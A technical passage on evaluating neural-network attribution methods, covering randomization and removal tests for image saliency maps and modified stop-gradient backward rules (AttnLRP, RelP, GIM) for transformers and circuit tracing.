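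The argument predicts partial similarity, mainly in maps that ignore signs. After randomization, a unit's gradient × input score is its activation times a random factor, so the size of the score tends to follow the activation, but its sign is unpredictable. This partial similarity resembles the correlation of about 0.4 that Sundararajan and Taly found between absolute-value maps from unrelated models. The argument doesn't justify a map that hardly changes after randomization. It also doesn't explain why positive-only rules give almost identical maps for two classes of the same trained network, when the gradient shows that the two logits respond differently to the pixels.

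### Skip connections

The third reason applies to networks with skip connections, such as ResNets. If an experimenter randomizes one layer, the part of the signal that bypasses it doesn't change. Binder and colleagues approximate the layers above as linear, which splits the output into two terms:

f(x) ≈ A(x; θ) + B(x)

Here θ is the randomized weights, and B(x) is the contribution through the skip connection. If the explanation method is linear, the map also splits into a part that depends on θ and a part that doesn't.

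In one experiment, randomizing one convolution near the end of a ResNet-34 barely changed the LRP map, and all 1,000 logits before and after were clearly correlated. The relevance passing through the skip connection stayed nearly the same, while the weaker relevance passing through the random weights changed a lot. A similar map is the right result here because the network's output is also similar.

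That explains results for single layers, but it is less relevant to the cascading test in which guided backpropagation did badly. Cascading randomization starts with the output layer, so the unchanged activations no longer lead to the original logits. Guided backpropagation also isn't linear, and it fails on VGG-16, which has no skip connections.

Binder and colleagues still accept that changing a model's weights should change its explanation. They consider the randomization test valid for checking whether the weights affect the map at all, but not for ranking methods by how much their maps change. In the published version, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2023) warn that tuning a method to do well on the test could select noisier explanations. They also doubt that the test is relevant to any use of a fixed, well-trained model. But people use maps to find out whether a model is well trained,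 and a map that stays the same when the output layer is randomized can't help them find out.

### Why an object map can win

An occlusion test has the advantage of changing the image and recording what the trained network does. But it measures the probability of only one class. In a photograph of one dog on a lawn, blurring the dog lowers the dog probability more than blurring the grass does, so a map that highlights the dog for every class will score well. Most ImageNet photographs have one main object, and guided backpropagation tends to find it.

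The choice of blur probably helps guided backpropagation as well. Averaging each pixel with its neighbours turns a row with brightness 1, 1, 1, 4, 4, 4 into 1, 1, 2, 3, 4, 4. Blurring changes only areas with edges or texture, which are the areas guided backpropagation highlights. Gradient × input can give a high score to a bright, uniform wall that blurring leaves unchanged. A fairer gradient method for this test would multiply the gradient by the difference between the original and the blurred image. Binder and colleagues did not include this method, or an edge detector as a control. They acknowledge that different ways of altering the image give different results, and that occlusion "is not a perfect criterion".

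Altered images can also mislead the network. In *New Definitions and Evaluations for Saliency Methods*, Gupta, Saunshi and colleagues (2022) studied tests that keep only the highest-ranked pixels and turn the rest grey. These tests score a map by the class's average probability as the number of kept pixels varies. For a photograph of a bird, the network gave "frog" a probability of at most 0.00001. The mask for "bird" scored about 0.90, but a mask optimized for the wrong label, "frog", still scored about 0.71, because the pattern of grey pixels had itself become evidence for the frog.

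Gupta and colleagues therefore test maps for several labels and require each score to stay close to the probability the network gives that label on the full image. They call it completeness when a map supports a label with high probability, and soundness when a map doesn't support a label with low probability. This catches deceptive masks, but it might not catch a map that ignores the class. If every label's map keeps the bird, the network still gives "bird" a high probability and "frog" a low one, as it did for the full image.

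### Removing pixels and retraining

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how much of the accuracy lost in a removal test is due to unfamiliar images. They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour. A ResNet-50 trained on normal images fell from 76.68% accuracy to 0.5%. A new network trained on the altered images reached 63.53%, so the images still contained much of the information, but the first network couldn't use it. Binder and colleagues' blurred patches alter the images much less, but their test still uses images unlike those in training.

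Hooker and colleagues' own test is ROAR, for "remove and retrain". It ranks the pixels of every training and test image with an explanation method, removes the highest-ranked ones, and trains new networks from scratch on the modified images. A good ranking should make accuracy fall sharply. They used ImageNet, Birdsnap (photographs of birds) and Food 101 (photographs of dishes), with five training runs per setting. For comparison, they ranked pixels at random and with a Sobel filter, a simple edge detector. The table gives test accuracy in percent.

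| Ranking | ImageNet, 10% removed | ImageNet, 90% removed | Birdsnap, 10% removed | Birdsnap, 90% removed | Food 101, 10% removed | Food 101, 90% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guided backpropagation | 72.29 | 70.38 | 58.47 | 59.76 | 80.06 | 75.69 |
| Gradient | 72.94 | 66.75 | 62.12 | 56.08 | 83.79 | 78.36 |
| Integrated gradients | 73.17 | 68.20 | 64.79 | 60.30 | 84.01 | 80.87 |
| Sobel filter | 72.89 | 65.94 | 59.73 | 44.33 | 81.17 | 69.58 |
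| Random | 72.65 | 63.53 | 60.11 | 38.12 | 80.66 | 68.37 |

When Hooker and colleagues removed 90% of the pixels, all three explanation methods did worse than random, and guided backpropagation was the worst on ImageNet. When they removed 10%, guided backpropagation did slightly better than random on all three datasets and beat the other two methods, although they describe all three as worse than random at every level of removal. Binder and colleagues blurred at most 13% of each image, so their study is more comparable to the 10% results, and the two studies agree better there than at 90%.

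Oddly, removing 90% of the pixels ranked by guided backpropagation reduced accuracy on Birdsnap less than removing 10%. This may be because Hooker and colleagues removed pixels with positive scores first, so those left at 90% had the most negative scores. In a guided map, these pixels often lie along edges, next to the positive ones, and could still show the bird's outline. Ranking pixels by absolute value instead of signed value improved guided backpropagation's result by about 8 percentage points at 90%. Removing pixels ranked by the average of the squared guided maps from 15 noisy copies of each image reduced accuracy on ImageNet to 15.53%.

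*Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) repeated ROAR on CIFAR-10. With guided backpropagation or integrated gradients, accuracy didn't fall until 70% of the pixels had been removed. Grad-CAM did much better, and another method did as well as Grad-CAM once its maps were smoothed.

Even without these complications, ROAR measures something other than how well a map explains the original network. Suppose two pixels contain the same information and the network uses only the first. A correct map highlights the first pixel, but when that pixel is removed, a new network learns to use the second, and accuracy stays the same. Hooker and colleagues recognize both this redundancy problem and the fact that the network they test is no longer the one they explained.

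### The shape of the removed area

Removing pixels can also add information. If the removed area is shaped like a bird, a retrained network can recognize the bird from the hole. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) found that this leakage strongly affects removal tests. The paper's alternative, ROAD ("remove and debias"), reduces the leakage and needs no retraining, which cuts computation by up to 99%. According to *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024), ROAD fills each gap with a noisy blend of the surrounding pixels, which makes the hole harder to detect.

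The shape of the removed region also affects accuracy after retraining. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, compared two pixel rankings that don't depend on the model, using photographs of 200 bird species. A retrained network reached 71% accuracy when a random half of the pixels was removed, but 28% when a random rectangle of the same area was removed. Scattered missing pixels are easy to guess from their neighbours, but a rectangle can cover the bird's whole head.

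They then blurred the maps of several explanation methods before running the tests. Blurring uses neither the network nor the image, so it can't add information about the network to a map. Yet it improved the ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD result in 78 of 81. So a better score alone doesn't show that a map contains more information about the network.

Song and colleagues also give an example with two pixels, each randomly 0 or 1, where the label is the value of the first. Suppose some models rely on the first pixel and others on the second. A correct map highlights the pixel its model uses, so for models that rely on the second pixel, ROAR removes that pixel and leaves the first, which still gives the label. A fixed map that always highlights the first pixel gets a better ROAR score, although it contains no information about the model.

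Binder and colleagues avoid part of this bias by removing same-sized squares for every method. But they choose the squares by average score, which favours maps whose high scores clump together.

### Repairing the randomization test

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024) tried to fix the randomization test with two new versions in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, a follow-up to their workshop paper *Sanity Checks Revisited*. Neither version keeps trained lower layers beneath random upper ones.

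The smooth model parameter randomisation test (Smooth MPRT) averages each map over 50 noisy copies of the image before comparing maps. It randomizes the parameters from the input upward, which destroys the strong activations that otherwise survive. As expected from the noise argument, averaging raised the similarity scores of gradient methods but barely affected those of guided backpropagation or the z-plus rule.

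But the largest difference in SSIM between methods fell only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18. Averaging more copies made little further difference. So the noise that averaging can remove accounts for only about a tenth of the largest gap on these networks.

Efficient MPRT doesn't compare the two maps pixel by pixel. It sorts a map's scores into bins and calculates their entropy, ξ = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of scores in bin i. The result is the relative increase in entropy after randomizing the whole network:

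(ξ_random − ξ_trained) / ξ_trained

If the scores split evenly between two bins, the entropy is log 2. If they split evenly among four bins, it is log 4, and the result is 1. Hedström and colleagues expect a random network's explanation to be more disordered.

Under this measure, guided backpropagation ranked above the gradient, possibly because it tends to reconstruct images. A trained network's guided map leaves out much of the background, while a random network's map includes more of the photograph and so has more varied scores. A gradient map looks noisy in both cases, so its entropy has less room to rise. The measure also ignores position. If the highlight moved from the cat to the dog but the distribution of scores stayed the same, the result would be 0.

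No method was best on every network, and in some cases random scores ranked above Grad-CAM, SmoothGrad or the ε rule. Hedström and colleagues also scored each test's reliability from 0 to 1 by whether its results stayed stable under small disturbances and changed under large ones. The original test never scored highest in 16 comparisons, but all the scores were between 0.52 and 0.74, and a test can be stable while measuring the wrong thing.

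Every method's explanations changed to some extent when the whole network was randomized, so Hedström and colleagues conclude that all the methods pass the yes-or-no version of the test. Guided backpropagation can pass this version and still fail when only the last layer of VGG-16 is randomized, because its maps depend on the lower layers, which are then left unchanged.

A change can also have a numerical cause. Kokhlikyan and colleagues suggest that random weights make a network's function less smooth, which makes integrated gradients harder to approximate. They recommend more steps along the path or smoother activation functions.

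### A method designed to pass

Gupta and Arora changed the explanation instead of the test. Their idea comes from gradient × input, whose scores add up to the logit in a ReLU network without biases, and they treat each score as a pixel's contribution to a class. Their method, competition between classes, keeps a pixel's score only if the chosen class has the most extreme score there, which removes pixels that support another class more strongly.

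With random weights, the chosen class wins few pixels, so the maps are nearly blank. In a trained network, the chosen class's logit is often two to four times as large as the others, so its votes are larger and more of them remain in the map. Gupta and Arora support this with a simplified model in which the gradients for two classes overlap on half the pixels. In simulations, the chosen class kept part of its total on both the shared and the unshared pixels.

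They also trained an AlexNet on MNIST with shuffled labels. The gradient × input map of a handwritten 3 still showed the digit, but the competitive map didn't. They judged these results by eye on a few images.

If a method's map goes blank when the network is randomized, that is weak evidence that its map for the trained network is right. An edge detector that shows its output only when the classifier's top probability is above 50% would also pass this test, because randomizing the output layer of a 1,000-class network would normally push that probability below 50%. Yet the classifier has no influence on which edges the detector draws. The competition between classes does use information about individual pixels, but crudely. A pixel that scores 2.01 for "cat" and 2.00 for "dog" keeps all 2.01 points for "cat", even though the two scores differ by only 0.01.

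### What each test can establish

A map that stays the same when only the output layer is randomized fails the randomization test, even if it has a good occlusion score. If the map does change, the test can't show whether the new map or the old one is correct.

An occlusion test can show that, for one way of altering the image, the top regions of one map affect a class's score more than the top regions of another map. Guided backpropagation has passed this test on ImageNet, so it can help someone find the part of a photograph that a prediction depends on. ROAR can show whether the pixels left after removal are enough to learn the labels, which is more useful for studying a dataset than for explaining a particular network.

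The same map can therefore do well on an occlusion test and badly on a randomization test. Suppose a photograph has a cat on the left and a dog on the right. Blurring the left side lowers the cat logit by 4 and raises the dog logit by 1. Blurring the right side lowers the dog logit by 3 and raises the cat logit by 1. A map that ranks the left side first for both classes matches the occlusion result for the cat but not for the dog. Running the occlusion test for both classes would reveal this mismatch without randomizing any weights.

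*On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025), a benchmark for satellite and aerial images, combines Efficient MPRT with a test that compares the maps for the correct class and another class. This test uses SSIM, so noisy maps still have an advantage. Blurring the regions that each class's map ranks highest would also show whether differences between the maps match differences in the network's behavior.

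## Frozen backward passes in transformers

Language models are usually transformers, which contain operations that ReLU image classifiers lack and that need backward rules of their own. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), represents each token as a vector, and updates the vectors layer by layer. Each layer adds its output to a running total for each token, called the residual stream. Three operations inside the layers matter here:

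- Attention moves information between tokens. Each token's vector produces a query, a key and a value. The network multiplies one token's query by the other tokens' keys to get attention scores, turns the scores into weights with a softmax, and adds up the values in those proportions.
- Normalization divides a vector by a measure of its own size. LayerNorm subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, while RMSNorm divides by the root mean square.
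- A gated layer computes two numbers for each hidden unit, passes one of them through a smooth relative of the ReLU, such as SiLU, and multiplies the results.

In all three, the network multiplies or divides one input-dependent quantity by another, and gradient × input handles this badly.

### Scores with the wrong total

For f(x, y) = xy at x = 2 and y = 3, the output is 6 and the gradient is (3, 2), so gradient × input gives each input a score of 6, for a total of 12. Dividing the vector (3, 4) by its length, 5, gives a first entry of 0.6, whose gradient is (0.128, −0.096). The scores are then 0.384 and −0.384, which sum to zero.

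Euler's theorem on homogeneous functions explains both totals. If multiplying every input by t multiplies the output by tᵏ, the gradient × input scores add up to k times the output. k is 1 for a linear function, 2 for a product of two inputs, and 0 for a normalization, because rescaling a vector doesn't change its normalized version.

*XAI for Transformers* (Ali, Schnake and colleagues, 2022) shows that the share of relevance that survives a backward step through LayerNorm is ε/(ε + variance), where ε is a small constant that the layer adds to the variance before taking the square root. With a variance of 1 and an ε of 0.00001, that is about one part in 100,000. Transformers usually normalize the residual stream just before they compute the logits, so the gradient × input scores of the vector entering that normalization sum to almost zero for every token the model could predict.

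Attention also changes the total of the gradient × input attributions. Suppose a token attends to two others with values 2 and 0, and their attention scores are also 2 and 0 because both depend on the same input. The attention weights are 0.88 and 0.12, and the output is 1.76, but the attributions add up to 2.18. The excess of 0.42 is the covariance between the attention scores and the values under the attention weights. Ali and colleagues proved that if the query also depends on the input, the excess is twice the covariance, assuming that the attention scores and inputs average zero under the weights.

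Individual scores can be accurate even when their total is wrong. In the product xy = 6, setting x alone to zero lowers the output by 6, as its gradient × input score predicts. The score becomes wrong when both factors depend on the same input. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an input X = 3 that produces a query of 4X = 12 and a key of 5X = 15. Their product is 180, so setting X to zero lowers it by 180. Gradient × input predicts a drop of 360, because it counts the effect of X once through the query and again through the key.

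### Four stop-gradient rules

The usual repairs keep the forward pass and treat some of its values as constants in the backward pass. Write sg(…) for a stop-gradient, which returns its contents unchanged but has a derivative of zero. Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, collect the rules in this form:

| Rule | Forward computation | Version used for the backward pass |
|---|---|---|
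| Half rule | x · y | ½ · x · y + ½ · sg(x · y) |
| Frozen normalization | (x − mean) / σ | (x − mean) / sg(σ) |
| Frozen attention | Σᵢ Aᵢvᵢ | Σᵢ sg(Aᵢ)vᵢ |
| Identity rule | z · g(z) | z · sg(g(z)) |

Here σ is the normalizing factor, Aᵢ is the attention weight on token i, and vᵢ is that token's value. Both columns give the same number in the forward pass. An engineer can add the stop-gradients to the model's code and then run ordinary gradient × input.

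The scores in all three examples now add up to the output. For xy at (2, 3), the half rule gives each input a score of 3, for a total of 6. Freezing the length of (3, 4) at 5 gives scores of 0.6 and 0, and freezing the attention weights in the two-token example gives scores of 1.76 and 0.

The identity rule covers activation functions of the form z · g(z). For GELU, g(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is less than z, and for SiLU it is the sigmoid function. Freezing g(z) makes the slope equal to the output divided by the input. For ReLU, that ratio is the same mask the ordinary gradient uses, so the rule changes nothing, but for smoother functions it can reverse the slope's sign. At z = −1, GELU outputs −0.159, so the frozen slope is 0.16, while the true slope is −0.08.

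If z rises from −1 to −0.9, the output falls slightly, to −0.166. The true slope predicts this fall, while the frozen slope wrongly predicts a rise. If z rises to 0, the output rises by 0.159, exactly as the frozen slope predicts. The frozen slope therefore suits an experimenter who wants to remove the unit's whole input, but not one who wants to change it slightly.

### The stand-in model

A frozen backward pass may look like a distorted gradient, but it is the exact gradient of another model. Let c(x) stand for all the values that the rules freeze, and write the network as f(x) = F(x, c(x)). The true gradient has two parts:

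∂F/∂x + (∂F/∂c) · (dc/dx)

The stand-in model h(x) = F(x, c(x₀)) always uses the attention weights, normalizing factors and gate values that the real network computed for a particular input x₀, so h(x₀) = f(x₀). The frozen pass computes the gradient of h, which is the first part of the sum. The half rule also computes the gradient of such a stand-in, one that replaces xy with ½ · x · sg(y) + ½ · sg(x) · y.

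If the rules freeze every nonlinear step, the stand-in model consists only of additions and fixed multiplications. Its gradient × input scores then sum to the logit minus the contribution from biases. The true gradient of a ReLU network has this property without any modification.

The explanation loses the second part of the sum, which contains every effect the input has by changing the frozen values, including its effect on where attention goes. Suppose a token can attend to two others with values 1 and 0, and its query q makes the attention scores 2q and 0. At q = 1, the weight on the first token is 0.88, and so is the output. The frozen pass attributes all 0.88 to the first token's value and nothing to the query, even though the output would be only 0.12 at q = −1. The map would correctly identify the token that supplied the content but would not show why the network attended to it.

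*Playing the Network Backward* describes explanations of this kind as conditioned on the realized attention pattern. For instance, in a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the word "capital" might matter mainly because it directs a later token's attention to "Dallas". A frozen pass would leave out that role, although "capital" could still receive a score for content it passes on through the value vectors. Freezing the normalization factors similarly hides how one layer's large output shrinks the other contributions at the next normalization, and freezing the gates hides why a gate was open.

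### Guided backpropagation under the same criterion

Guided backpropagation also leaves the forward pass unchanged, but its map can be the gradient of a model with a different output. In the cat-and-dog network, hidden units A and C are active and the cat logit is 5. The guided rule drops C because the backward signal at C is negative. Deleting C from the network gives a model whose gradient is the guided map, (2, 2), but whose cat logit at the same input is 6.

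Holding C's output constant instead of deleting it would restore the logit to 5. But C is active and passes on every small change in the input, so nothing in the forward pass justifies treating it as a constant. For the dog logit, the guided rule keeps C and drops A, so that map needs a different stand-in. Frozen rules give the same stand-in for all the logits, so the map for cat minus dog equals the cat map minus the dog map.

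Matching the network's output at one input is a weak requirement if a linear stand-in can include any constant, because any vector is the gradient of some linear function with the right output. A useful stand-in should add no hidden constants and should work for every output. These conditions are not enough, because the z-plus rule meets both but can discard negative weights. In the earlier example of a unit with inputs (2, 1, 3) and weights (3, 3, −2), the z-plus scores are those of a unit with weights (1, 1, 0), which also outputs 3 but lacks the negative weight through which x₃ lowered the output. Frozen rules keep the learned weights and fix only multipliers that the network computed for this input, apart from the halving at products. Experiments are still needed to determine whether such a stand-in predicts the effects of a real change.

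### Freezing attention or sending relevance through it

Ali and colleagues froze the attention weights and normalizing factors and left the rest of the backward pass unchanged. They tested the method on text classification, handwritten digits represented as graphs, and molecules, and report that it beat existing methods in most of the tests. It takes no more computation than gradient × input, because the stop-gradients reduce the work. According to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025), early versions like this one had no special rule for the activation functions between attention layers, which the identity rule handles.

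AttnLRP, which Achtibat and others introduced in 2024, sends relevance through the attention weights as well. You, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers*, set out its steps. Half the relevance of an attention output goes to the values and half to the weights. The weights' half passes through the softmax to the scores, and from there half goes to the queries and half to the keys. For the softmax, the score Zᵢ with weight Aᵢ receives

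R(Zᵢ) = Zᵢ · (R(Aᵢ) − Aᵢ · Σₖ R(Aₖ))

AttnLRP's rule for the softmax is gradient × input, written in terms of relevance. AttnLRP therefore keeps the true derivative at the softmax, where Ali and colleagues stop the signal. Its main change to attention is that it halves the signal at products.

AttnLRP's softmax formula doesn't conserve relevance locally in general, although You and colleagues describe the AttnLRP rules as doing so. If all the scores are equal, their relevance sums to zero, however much relevance reached the weights. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) correctly notes that AttnLRP relaxes strict conservation.

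Splitting relevance at each product has a further cost, because the result depends on how the software groups the factors. You and colleagues use x₁x₂x₃ at (2, 3, 4), where the output is 24:

| Method | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half rule, computed as (x₁x₂)x₃ | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Half rule, computed as x₁(x₂x₃) | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| Setting one input to zero | 24 | 24 | 24 |

Giving each factor a third would remove the dependence on grouping in this example, but software that processes one multiplication at a time can't easily do that. The effect also appeared in a small model that You et al. trained on MNIST digits. The model's attention had no softmax, so its matrices could be multiplied in either order, and the two orders gave different explanations.

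They then compared both approaches on BERT, using sentences and film reviews labelled by sentiment. Frozen attention agreed better with leave-one-out scores, which measure the change in output when one token is removed. The advantage came mostly from the middle and later layers, while sending relevance through the attention weights sometimes helped in earlier ones. AttnLRP still did better on tests that insert or delete many tokens. Both results can hold because deleting one token at a time can miss information that several tokens share.

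Freezing also helped locate objects in images. *Playing the Network Backward* reported a localization score of 0.711 on ViT-B/16 with frozen attention, compared with 0.624 when the full gradient passed through the attention block.

Tan and colleagues used AttnLRP to explain mistakes that language models made on ordinary benchmarks, including long agent tasks with an average input of 12,374 tokens. They found the first token at which a model went wrong, chose a token that would have put it back on track, and explained the difference between the two logits. Depending on the benchmark, only 17% to 41% of failures had a pair of tokens that met their requirements. The explanations were informative in some of these cases and unhelpful in others. Even a well-behaved rule therefore needs a question that can be expressed as a choice between two tokens, and most of the failures did not meet that condition.

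### Attribution patching and RelP

Interpretability researchers often want to score a model's components, such as attention heads or neurons, instead of its input tokens. The most direct method is activation patching. An experimenter runs the model on an original prompt and an altered one, then repeats the original run with one component's activation replaced by its value from the altered run. The component's effect is the resulting change in a chosen output measure, such as the difference between two logits.

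Each component needs its own run, which is too slow for models with many components. Attribution patching estimates all the effects from two forward passes and one backward pass:

estimated effect = (altered activation − original activation) · gradient

RelP, short for relevance patching, replaces the gradient in this formula with the backward signal from the modified rules. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tested it on sentences such as "Then, Anna and Ben went to the shop. Anna gave a book to", where the model should continue with "Ben". The altered prompt swaps the names. They used 100 pairs and measured how well the two estimates correlated with the effects from activation patching. Five of their eight models show the pattern:

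| Activations and method | GPT-2 Small | GPT-2 Large | Pythia-410M | Gemma2-2B | Qwen2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream, attribution patching | 0.753 | 0.740 | 0.695 | 0.391 | 0.230 |
| Residual stream, RelP | 0.968 | 0.853 | 0.874 | 0.769 | 0.549 |
| Attention outputs, attribution patching | 0.979 | 0.461 | 0.879 | 0.942 | 0.395 |
| Attention outputs, RelP | 0.962 | 0.965 | 0.903 | 0.956 | 0.569 |
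| MLP outputs, attribution patching | 0.195 | 0.006 | 0.501 | 0.910 | 0.471 |
| MLP outputs, RelP | 0.992 | 0.956 | 0.948 | 0.952 | 0.622 |

Across eight models, RelP matched activation patching more closely than the true gradient did in 23 of 24 comparisons. This is strong evidence that RelP's frozen rules can predict real effects better than the true gradient does. The experiment replaces whole activations, so the true gradient's accuracy for tiny changes gives it no special advantage.

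However, the experiment did not test the effect of freezing attention. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues froze the normalization and the activation gates and used the half rule for gated layers, but they left attention unmodified, so the stand-in model could still change where it attended. The results also come from one narrow task, and the correlations on the largest model, Qwen2-7B, remained modest.

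### Attention self-repair and GIM

Edin and colleagues found one reason even the true gradient explains attention scores poorly. If two tokens hold the same information and receive most of the attention, lowering one token's score moves its weight to the other, and the output hardly changes. They call this attention self-repair.

Suppose three tokens have attention scores (4, 4, 0) and values (1, 1, 0). The output is 0.991. Setting just one of the first two scores to 0 lowers the output by 0.009, but setting both to 0 lowers it by 0.324, about 19 times the sum of the separate effects.

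The derivative has the same problem. Let sⱼ be the attention weight on token j, and gⱼ the derivative of the logit with respect to that weight. The derivative with respect to the score is

sⱼ · Σₖ sₖ · (gⱼ − gₖ)

When two tokens carry the same information, the difference between their g values is close to zero. Other tokens may have different g values, but their weights are tiny. In the example, the derivative with respect to the first score is only 0.0045, although the two scores together matter a great deal.

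Edin and colleagues' method, GIM (gradient interaction modifications), combines frozen normalization and the half rule with a change to the softmax. In the backward pass, it divides the attention scores by a temperature greater than 1 and recomputes the softmax. At a temperature of 2, the weights in the example become (0.47, 0.47, 0.06), and the formula gives 0.030 instead of 0.0045.

This change fails the stand-in criterion. A model that used the flatter weights would output 0.94 instead of 0.991, so GIM doesn't compute the gradient of a model that matches the real one without an added constant. GIM has to be justified by how well it predicts the effect of changing several scores together. Edin and colleagues tested this on real models and found that GIM's predictions were closer than the ordinary gradient's. They also found self-repair, as defined by fixed thresholds, in every input they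 examined, on average 65 to 1,200 times per input.

Frozen attention avoids a vanishing derivative by giving the attention scores no relevance, while GIM enlarges the derivative so that queries and keys still receive credit. But a real change may alter only one of two redundant scores, and then the small derivative is correct. Edin and colleagues acknowledge this and call it naive to assume, as GIM does, that changes always affect all the interacting scores.

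They make a similar point about the half rule. The rule is exact when a change removes both factors of a product, but a single attention head might affect the query and not the key. Halving the head's score would then underestimate its effect, as in the product xy when only x goes to zero.

### Frozen components in circuit tracing

A circuit is a small set of components and their connections that accounts for a particular behaviour. *Circuit Tracing* (2025), by Ameisen, Lindsey and others at Anthropic, builds circuits from a substitute model in which cross-layer transcoders replace the original MLPs. These transcoders are separately trained networks whose units, called features, are meant to be easier to interpret than neurons. For a given prompt, the method also freezes the attention patterns and normalizing factors. The interactions between features are then linear, so the effect of one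 feature on another is a sum over fixed paths.

The transcoders only approximate the MLPs, so the method adds the differences as constants to make the replacement model's output match the original's. The graph shows these constants as error nodes, which lets a reader see how much of the result depends on them. A reader can't see this for the constants that guided backpropagation would need. The graph leaves out how the model computed its attention patterns, which can be the most interesting step when the answer depends on finding the right earlier token.

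Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) apply the same kind of freezing to the model's own neurons in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, which removes the transcoders and their errors. They also call their method RelP, but unlike Rezaei Jafari and colleagues they freeze the attention pattern, along with the normalization and the SiLU gates. Gated layers still contain a product after this freezing. Arora and colleagues use Euler's theorem to show that gradient × input would double the relevance at each gated layer, and they add the half rule to prevent this.

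To measure the strength of a connection between two neurons, they also stop the signal at the MLPs in between. This gives the direct effect of one neuron on the other, excluding paths through other neurons.

Arora and colleagues traced how Llama 3.1 8B Instruct answers a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The method selected 257 neurons, and they picked 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into groups such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Multiplying a group's activations by a chosen factor changed the model's top answer for five of the six groups. For example, suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states. On most of 50 similar questions, changing a single neuron's activation switched the answer from the capital to the state.

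These interventions are better evidence than the graph because they don't use the frozen stand-in. The group labelled "state" is a reason to be cautious about the graph, since it had high scores and a plausible label, but changing it did not change the top answer.

### Checking a circuit in the original model

Arora and colleagues test whole circuits in the unmodified model too. They keep the circuit's neurons as they are and replace every other neuron's activation with its average over a dataset, a procedure called mean ablation. If m is the chosen output measure, a circuit's faithfulness is

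(m with only the circuit intact − m with everything ablated) / (m of the full model − m with everything ablated)

A second measure, completeness, uses the same formula but ablates the circuit and keeps the rest of the model. An ideal circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0. Suppose the full model gives the right verb a logit 4 points higher than the wrong one, and the gap is 0 with everything ablated. If the circuit alone gives a gap of 3.6, its faithfulness is 0.9. If the rest of the model alone gives a gap of 0.2, the circuit's completeness is 0.05.

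The modified backward pass only ranks the neurons. The test runs the original model, so a misleading backward pass can't inflate its own result. But the test evaluates the selected neurons as a set and doesn't show that each neuron's score is right. Average activations may also differ from any input the rest of the model normally receives.

Arora and colleagues chose neurons in Llama 3.1 8B using 300 pairs of sentences where a verb must agree with its subject, then tested them on 40 new ones. About 200 neurons chosen with RelP gave almost perfect faithfulness and completeness. Integrated gradients needed more neurons to do as well, even though it used ten backward passes and RelP used one.

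Their circuits were also about 100 times smaller when built from the activations inside each MLP, before its final matrix mixes them, than when built from the MLP's outputs. This reduction also appeared with integrated gradients, so the frozen rules did not cause it. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues ran a similar test on the much smaller Pythia-70M and found RelP about as faithful as integrated gradients, with less computation.

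### Results on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) compares methods for finding circuits on several models and tasks, including arithmetic and multiple-choice questions. It ranks connections between large components, keeps a growing share of them, and replaces the rest with activations from an altered prompt. Two scores summarize faithfulness over all circuit sizes: CPR, the average faithfulness (higher is better), and CMD, the average distance between faithfulness and 1 (lower is better).

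Two of the methods described here have claims to the best result. Edin and colleagues call GIM the state of the art on the benchmark, and Arora and colleagues call RelP the best-performing attribution method. They mostly rely on different scores:

| Method | CPR, average over four models | CMD, average for Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.27 | 0.74 |
| Edge attribution patching (EAP) | 0.93 | 0.08 |
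| EAP with integrated gradients, along inputs | 1.56 | 0.10 |
| EAP with integrated gradients, along activations | 1.30 | 0.16 |
| GIM | 2.13 | not in this comparison |
| RelP | not in this comparison | 0.08 |

EAP applies attribution patching to connections, using the true gradient. The CPR figures come from Edin and colleagues and the CMD figures from Arora and colleagues.

GIM clearly leads on CPR, with the highest score in 10 of the 11 combinations of model and task. In the other, activation patching on individual connections scored 2.30 and GIM scored 2.24. On CMD, Edin and colleagues found GIM only comparable to EAP with integrated gradients.

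The case for RelP is weaker. Its CMD ties with plain EAP's at 0.08, and averaging the published task scores puts EAP slightly ahead, at 0.080 against 0.084. RelP was the sole top scorer on only one of the five tasks, the harder set of science questions, and Arora and colleagues reported the best of several variants. GIM is therefore the best of these methods for achieving a high CPR, but neither modified method has a demonstrated lead in CMD.

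The choice of score depends on what the circuit is for. A CPR above 1 means that the circuits favour the right answer more strongly than the full model does. If some components push towards the wrong answer, leaving them out might raise the gap between the logits from 4 to 6. This raises faithfulness to 1.5, which improves CPR and worsens CMD. Following the benchmark's practice, Edin and colleagues ranked connections by signed scores for CPR and by absolute scores for CMD. GIM's advantage therefore probably comes from distinguishing helpful connections from harmful ones, as they suggest. This helps to find the components that support an answer, but a circuit with a CPR of 2 or 3 doesn't reproduce the model's behaviour.

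### Cases where the modified rules do worse

In the patching experiment, RelP did worse than the ordinary gradient only on GPT-2 Small's attention outputs, where its correlation was 0.962 and the gradient's was 0.979. Arora and colleagues also found that RelP did not improve on integrated gradients for features extracted from the residual stream with a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to break activations into simpler parts.

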